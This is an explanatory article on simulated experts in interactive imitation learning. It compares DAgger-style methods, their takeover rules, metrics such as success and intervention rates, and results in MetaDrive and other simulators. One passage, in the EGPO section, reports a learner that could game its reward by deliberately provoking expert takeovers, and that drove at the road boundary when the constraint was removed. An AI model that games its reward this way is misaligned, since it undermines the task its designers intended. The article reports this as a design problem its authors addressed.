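# Simulated human experts in imitation-learning experiments

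## Interactive imitation learning and the part the expert plays

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program learns a skill by copying an agent that already has it. Researchers use it for robots, self-driving cars and game-playing programs, mostly where showing good behaviour is easier than writing rules for it. They call the agent being copied the expert and the program the learner. The first experts were people, but *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines the expert as one or more proficient agents, "human or otherwise". In interactive imitation learning, the expert corrects the learner as it practises, rather than only supplying recordings.

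Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, set a learner the task of driving a car down a two-lane road, weaving between parked vehicles. The *state* is the car's situation at one moment, which they describe with seven numbers: its distance from the median, its heading, its speed, the distance to each edge of the lane, and the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead in each lane. The *action* is a steering angle and a speed. A *policy* is a rule, here a neural network, that maps the state to an action. A *reward* is a number that scores each step, for instance a point per metre travelled and a large penalty for a collision.

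Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over an episode, which here is one drive from start to finish. An imitation learner usually gets only the expert's actions and no reward. A human driver also sees much more than seven numbers, and Kelly and colleagues include this difference in their notation, where the expert acts on the full state and the learner acts on a reduced observation of it.

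### Behaviour cloning and why its errors compound

The simplest method is behaviour cloning. An expert drives, a computer stores each state with the action the expert took there, and supervised learning fits a policy to the pairs. For continuous actions such as steering, the usual loss is the squared distance between the policy's action and the expert's, averaged over the recorded pairs (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*).

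A competent driver keeps to the lane, so the recordings contain almost nothing about what to do with two wheels on the verge. When the cloned policy drives by itself and steers slightly wrong, the car drifts towards the edge. There the network's output is close to a guess, which takes the car further out. This difference between the states the learner reaches and those in its training data is called distribution shift, or covariate shift.

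Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on how bad this can get. Suppose a drive lasts T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and the policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε on the states the expert visits. The learner's total penalty can then exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. Roughly, each of the T steps has a chance ε of a first slip, and a single slip can spoil all the steps that follow. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, isolated slips would add the equivalent of a tenth of one bad step, while the bound allows ten bad steps. This is a worst case, but the bound is tight because the penalty does grow this way on some problems.

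More demonstrations of the same kind may not improve a cloned policy. Ross and colleagues had a person demonstrate steering in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a floating track that the kart can fall off. The cloned policy did not improve as they added laps, because good laps are much alike and none includes a recovery from a mistake.

### DAgger

Their remedy was DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. For the car it runs as follows:

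1. The expert drives, and the recordings train a first policy by behaviour cloning.
2. The current policy drives, and the computer stores the states it reaches, verge included.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action they would have taken.
4. The new pairs join all the earlier ones.
5. Supervised learning fits a new policy to the whole collection, and the process returns to step 2.

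In the general version, either the expert's action or the learner's is chosen at random to move the car at each step. The probability of choosing the expert's action starts high and shrinks from round to round. The expert's label goes into the data either way.

Under some conditions on the loss, and with enough rounds, the excess cost falls from T²ε to about uTε, where ε is now the error of the best available policy on the states the learners visited. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the drive if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On a wide road the expert steers back within a few steps, so u stays small and the excess grows only in proportion to T. Beside a cliff u can be as large as T, and the advantage over behaviour cloning disappears. The guarantee therefore depends partly on how well the expert recovers from the learner's mistakes.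 Recovery was possible on the kart track, where, with one lap of about 1,000 data points per round, the policy no longer fell off after 15 rounds.

DAgger's advantage also depends on the learner. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, compared DAgger with human-centric sampling on 100 random grid worlds, using a computed, optimal expert. DAgger did clearly better when the learner was a linear model, but the two did equally well with deep decision trees, which could represent the expert's policy.

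DAgger requires an expert to name an action for every state the learner reaches. In a driving task, once the learner is always in control, the expert has to do this without its labels having any effect on the car. Santana points out that the method also commonly assumes one fixed answer per state. A program can easily meet these requirements, but people find such labelling hard. The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) reports that the expert in DAgger was usually another algorithm, because it had to relabel every sample. Ross and colleagues used a person as the expert for a kart-racing game and, for Super Mario Bros., a near-optimal planning program with full access to the game's internal state.

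### Who decides when the expert steps in

Kelly and colleagues designed HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger) around the idea that people give better labels when they have sole control of the car. The learner drives while a human expert watches. When the expert judges that the car has entered an unsafe state, they take over, bring it back to safety and return control. The computer records the expert's actions only during these interventions.

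Kelly and colleagues started every method with behaviour cloning on 10,000 labels, then ran five further rounds of about 2,000 labels each. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger with the same human-labelled approach. On a real car with simulated obstacles, HG-DAgger's policy had no collisions or road departures in the test data. DAgger's had one collision and one departure, and behaviour cloning's had one collision and six departures. These counts are very small, and Kelly and colleagues treat them only as a reason for further tests. They also acknowledge that the method does not suit tasks in which a person cannot spot danger and react quickly.

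Later work writes the expert's decision to intervene as a function. In HG-DAgger, the function depends only on whether the state is safe. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) makes it depend on both the state and the learner's proposed action. Its value is 1 when the human would reject that action and 0 otherwise. The car follows the expert's policy when the value is 1 and the learner's when it is 0. Anyone who programs a simulated expert has to specify which version of the function it uses, which a human driver never has to do.

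Robot-gated methods use the learner's own outputs, rather than the expert's judgment, to determine who acts. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) trains several networks on the same task and uses their average output as the learner's action. The networks tend to disagree where there are few recordings, so the variance of their outputs serves as a measure of uncertainty. The learner may act only if this variance is below one threshold and the gap between its action and the expert's is below another.

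Checking that second condition requires the expert's action, and the algorithm also stores that action at every step, so the expert has to supply actions throughout. *CubeDAgger* (2025) interprets the algorithm the same way, and counts the constant supply of expert actions as an advantage because it removes the delay of a human decision. Later comparisons often keep only the doubt test, which does not need constant expert actions, so "EnsembleDAgger" in a results table may not be exactly the 2018 method.

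Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, argue that doubt alone is not enough to decide when to call the human, because a familiar state, such as a narrow gap between two parked cars, can still need precise steering. Their method calls the human when a state is novel, again measured by the variance of an ensemble, or when it is risky, meaning that a learned estimate of the chance of finishing the task is low. The human sets a budget, say 1% of steps, and the program sets each threshold so that about 1% of the states seen so far exceed it. Control returns to the learner only when its action is close to the human's and the risk is below the median risk. This stricter test makes interventions fewer and longer.

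| Method | Who watches | What decides that the expert acts | What the training data for the policy gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | The expert, during the drive or on replay | A weighted coin | The expert's action at every state visited |
| HG-DAgger | The expert, throughout | The expert's judgement | The expert's actions during interventions |
| EnsembleDAgger (2018 form) | The expert, throughout | Doubt, and distance from the expert's action | The expert's action at every state visited |
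| ThriftyDAgger | Nobody, until the program calls | Novelty or risk | The expert's actions during interventions |

Hoque and colleagues tested their method, ThriftyDAgger, with a person using a keyboard to guide a simulated robot arm in threading a ring over a peg. The trained policy succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger and 24 for behaviour cloning. In a separate study, ten people each supervised three such robots at once. They completed an average of 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger, which required them to monitor all three robots.

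*Pixel-UMI* (2026) still separates human-gated approaches, in which operators decide when to take control, from robot-gated ones, which request interventions within a supervision budget. In *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotic systems, Gao, Gautam and colleagues point out that fewer interventions may reduce cost, but that withholding necessary help can undermine safety or leave the task unfinished. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) credits human-gated methods with strong results in practice, even though long stretches of expert control can take the system far from the states the learner would reach. *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) objects to the labour HG-DAgger requires, because it ties an expert to each robot. Its own method requests help when the measured contact force differs from the predicted force.

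### What experimenters count

Comparing these methods takes at least two kinds of measure, one for how well the learner performs and one for how much work the expert does. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) define the usual ones in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*. *Success rate* is the share of test episodes in which the learner reaches its goal without the expert. *Expert data usage* is the number of training steps in which the expert supplied the action, and dividing it by the total number of training steps gives the *intervention rate*. *Expert-involved steps* are those in which the expert had to watch or act, and they serve as a proxy for the expert's effort. Under a human-gated method every step counts as expert-involved, because the expert is watching even when the learner acts, while under a robot-gated method only the steps in which the expert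 acts count.

Cai and colleagues gave each method 2,000 expert-involved steps in MetaDrive, a driving simulator with heavy traffic. Their own method, AIM, is robot-gated and uses earlier interventions to learn where the expert is likely to step in.

| Method | Expert data usage | All training steps | Intervention rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 2,000 | 2,000 | – | 0.33 |
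| HG-DAgger | 900 | 2,000 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 2,000 | 3,600 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 2,000 | 9,500 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| AIM | 1,900 | 7,700 | 0.24 | 0.82 |

The expert succeeded in 84% of episodes, so AIM nearly matched it. But the budgets are equal only by a count that leaves out the time an expert spends waiting to be called. As a result, ThriftyDAgger's learner got almost five times as much driving as HG-DAgger's and more than twice as many expert actions.

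That seems too generous for a person, because someone who looks up from other work needs a moment to see where the car is and what it is about to hit. Hoque and colleagues account for this by defining burden as the number of switches to human control multiplied by the sum of the delay per switch and the average length of an intervention. In their ring-and-peg training runs, ThriftyDAgger called for fewer interventions per successful episode than HG-DAgger (0.88 against 1.49) but more human actions (43.6 against 20.3). With these averages in the formula, ThriftyDAgger is less of a burden only if each switch causes a delay of about 38 steps or more. The formula also leaves out time spent watching, which is the main thing HG-DAgger requires of the person. I wouldn't trust the number of interventions or the number of actions alone as a measure of human effort.

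### An expert for every run

Whichever gate a method uses, the expert has to be available throughout training. Researchers can reuse recordings made for behaviour cloning with any number of learners, but corrections are harder to reuse because each learner makes its own mistakes and reaches its own states. A second run with a different random starting point therefore needs the expert again.

The MetaDrive comparison shows how much expert time these experiments can require. It covered five interactive methods, each trained with five different random seeds, at 2,000 expert-involved steps per run. That makes about 50,000 expert-involved steps for a single simulator, not counting further runs to test the effect of changing a setting. Cai and colleagues say that experiments with real participants take a long time and that their results vary significantly between trials. They used a trained neural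 policy as the expert instead.

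## What a simulated expert consists of

A simulated expert is a program that replaces the human expert in an experiment on interactive imitation learning. It needs a policy, which gives the action the expert would take in each state, and a takeover rule, which determines when the expert acts instead of the learner. The two are separate, so a programmer can change one without changing the other.

The takeover rule matters more for some methods than for others. DAgger can work without one, while HG-DAgger relies on one at every step. A robot-gated method may still need one, even though the learner decides when to ask for help. In the AIM experiments, Cai and colleagues started every method with two drives under the expert's supervision, and the simulated expert needed a rule for when to interrupt those drives.

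### Training the policy

A neural expert is a simulated expert whose policy is a trained neural network. Cai and colleagues trained the neural expert for AIM for 20 million steps with PPO-Lagrangian, a reinforcement-learning algorithm with a safety constraint. They used the same algorithm and number of steps in their other 2025 paper, on Predictive Preference Learning (PPL).

In MetaDrive, a driving policy receives 259 numbers at each step. They cover the car's speed, heading and steering, its distance from the lane boundaries, the direction of the next checkpoints, and 240 readings from a simulated laser scanner with a range of 50 metres. The policy returns two numbers between −1 and 1, one for steering and one for acceleration.

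Training also needs a score. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, trained an earlier neural expert for the same simulator and describe the usual one. The reward is the distance gained along the route at each step, plus 20 points for reaching the destination. A separate cost of 1 applies to every collision with a vehicle, cone or warning triangle. PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, improves a policy by trial and error while limiting how far each update can change it. The Lagrangian part adds a constraint, so that the policy should collect as much reward as it can while the average cost per drive stays below a limit d. The algorithm does this by maximising

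total reward − λ × (total cost − d)

where λ is a price on collisions. It raises λ while the cost is above the limit and lowers λ when the cost is below. Nobody has to decide beforehand how many metres of progress a collision is worth.

The scale of the training run makes a large difference to an expert's performance. Peng and colleagues trained their expert with batches of 160,000 steps, doubled the penalty for collisions and added further penalties for dangerous actions. This expert reached the destination in 86% of test drives. A policy trained with the same algorithm, but with batches of 2,000 steps and about 200,000 steps in total, reached it in 43%. Even the better policy averaged 1.26 collisions per drive.

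The experts that Cai and colleagues trained are about as good, with success rates of 84% for AIM and 83% for PPL. They attribute the failures to rare scenes that are hard even for a well-trained policy. They also trained neural experts for two tasks with a simulated robot arm. The expert for wiping marks off a board succeeded 84% of the time. The expert for placing a metal ring over a cylinder succeeded 60% of the time, because a small misalignment is enough to spoil the grasp, but it still counts as an "expert" here because the term means a policy good enough to teach from.

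In both AIM and PPL, the learner never receives the reward. The expert trained for 20 million steps with a reward at every step, which is more than 550 hours of driving at ten steps a second, the rate in the PPL experiments. The AIM learner drove for 7,700 steps, or about 13 minutes at the same rate, and learned only from the expert's actions. An expert can be trained this way only if someone has already written a usable reward for the task, and in that case reinforcement learning can produce a competent driver without a teacher. Because the driving problem was already solved, the experiments are of interest for what they show about methods of teaching.

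### Four takeover rules

Researchers have defined the takeover rule in quite different ways. In the table, a is the learner's proposed action, a* is the expert's action in the same state, and p(a) is the probability density of a under the expert's policy.

| Where the rule comes from | The expert takes over if | Control returns to the learner |
|---|---|---|
| AIM (2025) | ‖a − a*‖² > ε | Once the squared difference is ε or less |
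| EGPO (2021) | p(a) < η | At the next step where p(a) is at least η |
| PPL (2025) | The path predicted for the next H steps contains a crash or leaves the road, or its average speed is too low | After H steps |
| Zhu and colleagues (2026) | c(t−w) + … + c(t) > α, where c is the cost of each step | When it is safe, with no formula given |

The AIM rule compares the learner's action with the expert's, so it needs the expert's action even while the learner is driving, which is hard for a person to supply but easy for a network. Cai and colleagues set the threshold ε to the mean squared difference between the learner's actions and the recorded expert actions, so the expert steps in when the learner is further off than average. They compute this mean from the opening drives and give no separate value for the threshold during those drives. In MiniGrid, a maze of rooms where the only actions are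 to turn left or right, move forward and open a door, any difference triggers a takeover. AIM's own criterion for calling the expert also comes from this test, which labels the examples the learner uses to learn when to ask.

A squared difference does not depend on circumstances, so an error of 0.2 counts the same on an empty road as beside a row of cones. EGPO (Expert Guided Policy Optimization), the method in the 2021 paper, uses more of the network's output. Its expert policy is stochastic, meaning it outputs a distribution over actions and draws one from it. The expert takes over when the learner's action is improbable under that distribution. Peng and colleagues write p(a) as a number between 0 and 1 and treat a threshold of η = 1 as the extreme case in which the expert supplies all the data. For continuous actions such as steering, however, p(a) is a density, which can exceed 1.

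For a Gaussian policy with standard deviation σ, p(a) < η exactly when the squared difference exceeds 2σ² ln(1/(ησ√(2π))), provided that ησ√(2π) is below 1. EGPO's rule is therefore the AIM rule with a different threshold when σ is fixed. In a trained policy, however, σ can vary between states, so the threshold can vary too. When η is small, the learner is allowed larger errors in states where the expert's distribution is wider.

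PPL's rule for driving does not use the expert's action. Every ten steps, a program predicts the path the car would take if it repeated the learner's proposed action for the next H = 10 steps, or one second. Cai and colleagues compute this path either in the simulator or with a simple model of the car's motion that treats all other traffic as stationary. For the robot arm, the expert takes over when the reward summed along the predicted path falls below a threshold, 1 for wiping and 2 for the ring. In those two tasks, the hidden reward that trained the expert also determines when the learner gets help during the experiment.

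*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) simulates an expert that can react late. The expert takes over when the cost summed over a recent window exceeds a threshold, α. A low α represents an attentive supervisor, while a high α represents one who is distracted or waits to see whether the learner will recover. When the expert is a program, the cost of a step is the squared difference between the learner's action and the expert's, as in AIM. The paper uses this version for Humanoid, a simulated body that people find too difficult to control.

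### One drive under all four rules

Suppose the expert would steer 0.10 at every step of a drive and the learner steers 0.30, with no difference in acceleration. The squared difference between their actions is then 0.20² = 0.04 at every step.

If the squared difference stays at 0.04 throughout the drive, the expert never takes over under the AIM rule with ε = 0.05, but takes over at the first step with ε = 0.03. If the threshold is the mean squared difference, as Cai and colleagues define it, the threshold is also 0.04. The squared difference never exceeds it, so the expert never takes over.

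These answers assume that the expert always gives exactly 0.10, but in the AIM algorithm the expert draws its action from a distribution. If the draws have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the squared difference exceeds 0.05 at about 41% of steps, even though neither policy's average action has changed.

The same Gaussian can illustrate EGPO's rule. Its density is 3.99 at the mean and falls by a factor of e² two standard deviations away, where the learner's 0.30 lies. That gives p(a) = 0.54, so the expert takes over at once if η is 1. Peng and colleagues found that performance declined as η rose above 0.05. At η = 0.05, the learner would keep control until its action differed from the expert's mean by about 0.30. If the standard deviation is 0.40 or more, the density is below 1 everywhere, so with η = 1 the expert would take over even from a learner that copied its average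 action exactly.

Under PPL's rule, whether the expert intervenes depends on what lies ahead, so the numbers 0.10 and 0.30 can't decide it alone. On a wide, empty road, steering at 0.30 for a second may leave the car safely in its lane. If a cone is just in front, the same action makes the expert intervene immediately. A car moving at 36 km/h covers ten metres in a second, so an obstacle 15 metres away does not yet trigger an intervention. The expert can intervene even when the learner agrees with it, because an action that is right at the start of a bend may take the car off the road if held for a second.

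The summed cost grows by 0.04 per step. It reaches 1.00 after 25 steps and 1.04 after 26, so an expert with α = 1 takes over at the 26th step. An expert with α = 2 and w = 30 never takes over, because the window covers only the current step and the 30 before it, and the sum levels off at 31 × 0.04 = 1.24. However, a single step with a difference above 1.42 would make this expert take over.

With the same two policies, expert data usage on a drive of 100 steps could be anything from 0, with ε or α set high, to 100, under EGPO's rule with η = 1. To interpret that number, readers need to know the takeover rule and its threshold, not just the expert's network.

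### EGPO's guardian

Peng and colleagues tested the takeover rule separately by keeping their expert policy and replacing the density test with a hand-written rule, under which the expert took over whenever the car came too close to another vehicle or the edge of the road. The learner's success rate without the expert fell from 85% to 57%. They attribute the drop to the difficulty of listing rules for every dangerous situation. This comparison covers one hand-written rule in one simulator, and a better rule might have done well, but the size of the drop is a reason to treat the takeover rule as a serious part of the design.

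The expert policy and the takeover rule together form a *guardian*, named after the instructor who sits beside a student driver. Unlike the learner in HG-DAgger, this one also learns by reinforcement from its own driving, and in the main experiments it receives the reward. Because the expert drives well and earns reward while in control, a learner trained only to increase the total reward can do best by provoking takeovers.

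To prevent this, Peng and colleagues gave the learner its own Lagrangian constraint, which penalizes each step on which the expert acts and aims to limit these to 20 per drive, in drives of up to 1,500 steps. When they removed the constraint, the learner drove straight at the road boundary and failed every test. In states where the expert took over, a further term in the training loss raises the estimated value of the expert's action and lowers that of the actions the learner would choose.

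With all these parts in place, the learner succeeded 85% of the time, close to the expert's 86%. Behaviour cloning and DAgger, trained on 250,000 steps from the same expert, reached 57% and 66%. When Peng and colleagues set the reward to zero, so that the learner had only interventions to learn from, it still reached 79%. This version is the closest to the kind of imitation learning used in HG-DAgger.

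Peng and colleagues also tested partly trained versions of the expert, with success rates of 60% and 30%. These led to more collisions during training and to learners that collected less reward. Peng and colleagues suggest that an immature policy triggers the takeover rule erratically. That seems plausible, because EGPO uses the expert's policy both to judge the learner's actions and to correct them, so a flaw in the policy affects both. PPL's rule would still detect an approaching crash if the expert's policy were bad, but the expert might respond badly. The safety guarantee that Peng and colleagues derive for training also depends on how often the expert itself acts unsafely.

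### Other artificial teachers

Several other kinds of program can fill a teacher's place, and results obtained with one do not automatically hold for another.

A scripted controller follows instructions written for the task, and a planner searches through possible futures before each move. The planner that Ross and colleagues used for Super Mario Bros. could simulate exactly what each action would lead to, while their learner had only features of the game image and a short record of recent frames and actions. A neural expert does not simulate the future when it acts, but relies on what training has stored in its weights. It can give a probability for any action, which EGPO's rule requires and a planner that outputs only its best move cannot provide.

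In preference learning, a person gives no demonstrations but watches two short stretches of behaviour and indicates which is better. The learner infers a reward from many such choices. A reward oracle replaces the person by adding up a known reward for each stretch and choosing the higher total. Zhu and colleagues report that most robotics research on learning from human preferences uses such oracles to save money, and point out that the oracles' answers lack the noise in human ones. An oracle and a simulated expert can use the same function. In the Humanoid experiment, the cost function built from the expert's policy determined when the expert took over and also supplied the preference answers for one of the rival methods.

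An expert made by behaviour cloning on recordings of people may reproduce some of their habits and mistakes. The neural experts in MetaDrive learned from reward alone, so they resemble human drivers only as far as the reward and the road lead both to the same behaviour. Cloning can also replace just the takeover rule. Peng and colleagues mention an earlier scheme by Saunders and colleagues in which a network trained on human examples decides when to stop a learner in danger, but does not then demonstrate the right action.

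In distillation, engineers train one network to copy another, often because the copy is smaller or can run on less information. The target is the teacher's behaviour, so a learner that matches it has succeeded. A neural expert can be technically identical to such a teacher, and an experiment with one directly tests whether a learner can copy that network efficiently. But if researchers claim that the method would save a human supervisor's time, they are using the network as a substitute for a human who took no part in the experiment.

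### From planners to neural experts

The first DAgger experiments, in 2010, already used algorithmic experts. Ross and colleagues' Mario planner was a good player to learn from, and they did not present it as an imitation of a human player. Their experiment is therefore closer to distillation than to a simulation of human teaching. The same could be said of the optimal expert that Laskey and colleagues computed for their grid worlds in 2016.

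By 2021 the expert's role had changed. In the EGPO paper, Peng and colleagues describe their guardian as playing the part of the human expert, and they planned to replace it with people later. They had already run a small trial in which a staff member supervised the learner with a steering wheel. The two 2025 papers, both by Cai and colleagues, go further in their wording. In the AIM paper they use neural policies "to approximate human policies", and in the PPL paper they call them proxy human policies. Both papers cite the EGPO work and a 2023 paper on preference learning by Hejna and colleagues as precedents. Peng and Zhou co-wrote the EGPO, AIM and PPL papers, so three of the four takeover rules come from closely connected work in the same simulator.

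Artificial experts are now easy to obtain. In the introductory tutorial for imitation, a Python library of imitation-learning algorithms, the user trains an expert by reinforcement learning and then clones it. The library can also load a saved policy, which saves the training time. Meta-World's *Expert Trajectories* page offers a ready-made expert policy for each of the benchmark's simulated tasks, such as reaching and sweeping, to generate data for imitation learning. A ready-made policy supplies only the actions, so anyone using it to supervise a learner still has to choose a takeover rule.

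In 2026, Zhu and colleagues chose between human experts and a program depending on whether people could manage the task. Human experts supervised three simulated driving tasks in which the only controls were acceleration and steering. For Humanoid, the researchers followed what they call common practice and used a program as the expert.

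## What a simulated expert makes measurable

Researchers usually give practical reasons for replacing a person with a program. *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest list. Its learners have a reward as well as an adviser, but most of the list applies equally to imitation. Participants cost money, and more if they need special skills. Recruiting and training them takes time, and the study needs ethics approval. People differ in knowledge, speed and teaching style, so comparing two methods reliably takes a large sample. They also change during the study as they learn the task or tire of it. A program costs little to run, and researchers can reset it before every trial.

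*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) says that most algorithm development relies on simulated humans because real-world experiments are slow and expensive. In its own human study, four participants supervised a simulated robot on two tasks under six methods, for a total of 48 runs, or 12 per person. Each person used each method only once per task, and had much more practice by the twelfth run than at the first. To shorten the training, the researchers also narrowed the range of starting positions for these runs, which changed the task.

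Bignold and colleagues demonstrated their approach on a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They created 36 simulated advisers that differed in accuracy and availability, and ran 100 experiments with each. With a human adviser, 3,600 sessions of only ten minutes each would take 600 hours. In a companion paper, *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), they again ran 100 experiments for every combination of learner and adviser. They recommend simulated users for early development but call them "no replacement for actual humans". *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also describes them as a way to save time early on, and reports that results with them can differ from results with people.

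Because runs with a simulated expert are easy to repeat, researchers can also do more ablations, which are reruns with one component removed or changed to measure how much it contributes. Cai and colleagues had people supervise one full comparison of methods for PPL, but used only the neural expert for the ablations, which covered nine variants of the algorithm. Removing the preference-based loss lowered the success rate from 0.81 to 0.42, and removing the behaviour-cloning loss lowered it to 0.04.

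### Tasks that people cannot control by hand

For some tasks, no person could act as the expert. In *Fleet-DAgger* (2022), Hoque, Chen and colleagues studied how a few supervisors should divide their attention among many robots. The simulated robots were a walking humanoid, a four-legged machine and a four-fingered hand that manipulates a cube. Controlling them requires setting 21, 12 and 16 numbers respectively at every step, far more than a person can set at once with a gamepad. Policies trained by reinforcement learning acted as the supervisors.

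The researchers simulated 100 robots and ten supervisors for 10,000 steps, and repeated each run with three seeds. They also varied the number of supervisors from 1 to 50. Their main measure, *return on human effort*, is roughly the fleet's total reward divided by the time supervisors spend helping. In the two walking tasks, this return was highest with ten supervisors, although larger teams completed more tasks. Finding this with human supervisors would have been very difficult, because the study would have needed up to 50 of them at once.

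The same researchers also ran a physical experiment with two human supervisors and four robot arms. A supervisor only had to choose which of four directions to push a block. Each trial lasted 250 steps, or 1,000 robot actions in total, compared with a million in each simulated run.

Whether a person can control a robot also depends on the controls. In *SLIM* (2025), people operating a legged robot that had an arm were slower and less accurate than a trained policy, and fatigue sometimes affected their accuracy despite a break at least every half hour. *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation* (2026) describes a system in which a person directs the movement of a robot hand while a trained controller manages its contacts with the object. The system averaged 75% success on seven difficult tasks where earlier systems consistently failed. Better controls may therefore let people perform some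 tasks that now require a simulated expert.

### How AIM learns when to ask

The experiments with AIM, by Cai and colleagues, show most of these advantages in one place. AIM's main component is a learned score, Q(s, a), which estimates how likely the expert is to intervene if the learner takes action a in state s. The training data are states in which the expert has acted. If a* is the expert's action in such a state and a is the learner's current choice, the loss is the average of

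(Q(s, a*) + 1)² + f × (Q(s, a) − 1)²

where f is 1 if ‖a − a*‖² > ε and 0 otherwise. Training therefore moves the score towards −1 for the expert's own actions and towards +1 for learner actions that differ too much from them.

This loss applies only to states where the expert has acted. An added temporal-difference loss extends the score to other states by pulling Q(s, a) towards 0.99 times the highest score available in the next state. A score of 1 then becomes about 0.90 ten steps earlier. The learner can therefore request help before it makes the mistake, which it could not do using only a measure of its uncertainty about the current state.

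The learner calls the expert when its score for a state exceeds a threshold, β. The program sets β so that 5% of the states recorded while the learner was in control have higher scores. Once called, the expert keeps control until its action and the learner's are close again, so it can act in much more than 5% of steps. In MetaDrive, it acted in 24% of steps.

Cai and colleagues say that requests become rarer because scores fall as the learner improves. That can't be the whole explanation, because the program keeps recalculating β from the current scores. If all the scores fall together, β falls too, and 5% of the recorded states still exceed it. Requests can become rarer only if the states the learner now reaches score lower than the older ones in the record, which is plausible for a learner that has stopped drifting towards the verge.

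On a simple test road, AIM eventually stopped calling the expert. The road had a straight section with traffic cones and one roadblock. After 2,000 training steps, AIM called the expert only near the cones and the roadblock. After 3,000 it no longer called at the roadblock, and after 4,000 it made no calls. ThriftyDAgger called the expert almost continuously along the straight section during the first 2,000 steps and was still calling near the obstacles after 4,000.

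### Equal budgets and repeated seeds

A fair test of a rule for asking the expert for help has to keep everything else the same. Cai and colleagues gave every method the same opening drives and the same budget of 2,000 expert-involved steps. In every interactive method, they trained the learner in the same way to imitate the expert's recorded actions. They ran each method with five random seeds, which determine a program's random choices, and tested each resulting policy on 50 drives without the expert.

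In MetaDrive, AIM reached 0.82, close to its expert's 0.84 and well above HG-DAgger (0.61) and ThriftyDAgger (0.58). The second test used MiniGrid, the maze of rooms. The table includes PVP (Proxy Value Propagation), an earlier human-gated method that also learns a score from interventions.

| Method in MiniGrid | Expert data usage | All training steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural expert | – | – | 0.78 |
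| Behaviour cloning | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.01 |
| HG-DAgger | 200 | 2,000 | 0.20 |
| PVP | 200 | 2,000 | 0.34 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 2,000 | 5,600 | 0.38 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 2,000 | 7,400 | 0.42 |
| AIM | 400 | 4,400 | 0.63 |

AIM did less well here relative to its expert, but it beat ThriftyDAgger with a fifth as many expert actions. In MetaDrive, the two methods used almost the same number.

The repeated seeds show whether such gaps are larger than chance would produce. In MetaDrive, the standard deviation of the success rate across seeds was 0.06 for AIM and 0.07 for HG-DAgger. With five runs per method, the gap of 0.21 is about five times its standard error, so chance is a poor explanation for it. The absolute success rates are probably a little high, because Cai and colleagues report the best saved version of the policy from each run. The standard deviation also leaves out the differences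 between teachers that a human study would include, because the same network was the expert in all five runs.

The ablations used the same 2,000-step budget. Without the temporal-difference loss, AIM's success rate in MetaDrive fell to 0.57, about the same as ThriftyDAgger's. When the researchers used the labels of +1 and −1 as rewards instead of direct targets for the score, the success rate fell to 0.61. AIM's lead in MetaDrive therefore depends both on comparing the learner's actions with the expert's and on how it spreads the score to new states.

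### Asking the expert at every state

When a human supervisor lets the learner drive, nobody records what the supervisor would have done. Experimenters can query a neural expert for its action in any state, even when the learner is in control. Cai and colleagues used this to measure how often the learner deviates from the expert in dangerous situations, including those where the learner never requested help.

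They define a state as safety-critical if the expert's action there is large, meaning that

√(steering² + acceleration²) > 0.5

The *deviation ratio* is the share of these states in which the squared difference between the learner's action and the expert's exceeds ε. AIM's ratio fell faster than those of the other two robot-gated methods, EnsembleDAgger and ThriftyDAgger. After about 5,000 training steps, it nearly matched the ratio for PVP, which requires the expert to watch throughout. AIM also called the expert less often than EnsembleDAgger and ThriftyDAgger did during the first 4,000 steps.

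A success rate shows only that some drives fail. The deviation ratio can reveal a dangerous habit before it causes a crash, and can show whether a method fails to request help when it should. To measure the ratio with a human expert, researchers would have to replay the drives and ask what the person would have done at each step where they did not act. In an average AIM run, the expert acted in 1,900 of 7,700 steps, which leaves 5,800 to label, about three times as many as the expert handled during the run. The person would also have to label them without feeling the car respond, which HG-DAgger was meant to avoid.

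The definition of danger is rather loose, though. Cai and colleagues describe these states as sudden braking or sharp turns, but the formula doesn't use the sign of the acceleration. Accelerating at 0.6 on a straight, empty road therefore counts as safety-critical, just as braking at 0.6 does. Deviating from the expert is also not always a mistake, because the expert fails in 16% of test drives. The ratio measures agreement with this particular expert when it accelerates, brakes or steers hard. That is still useful for comparing methods that all learned from the same expert.

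Researchers can use a trained policy for measurement even when people do the teaching. In a separate pilot study, Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded eight people supervising three simulated tasks, for 24 runs in all. They then trained a reference policy for each task, along with functions that estimate how promising a state or an action is, so they could score each human takeover and correction against a common standard.

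### What the effort count stands for

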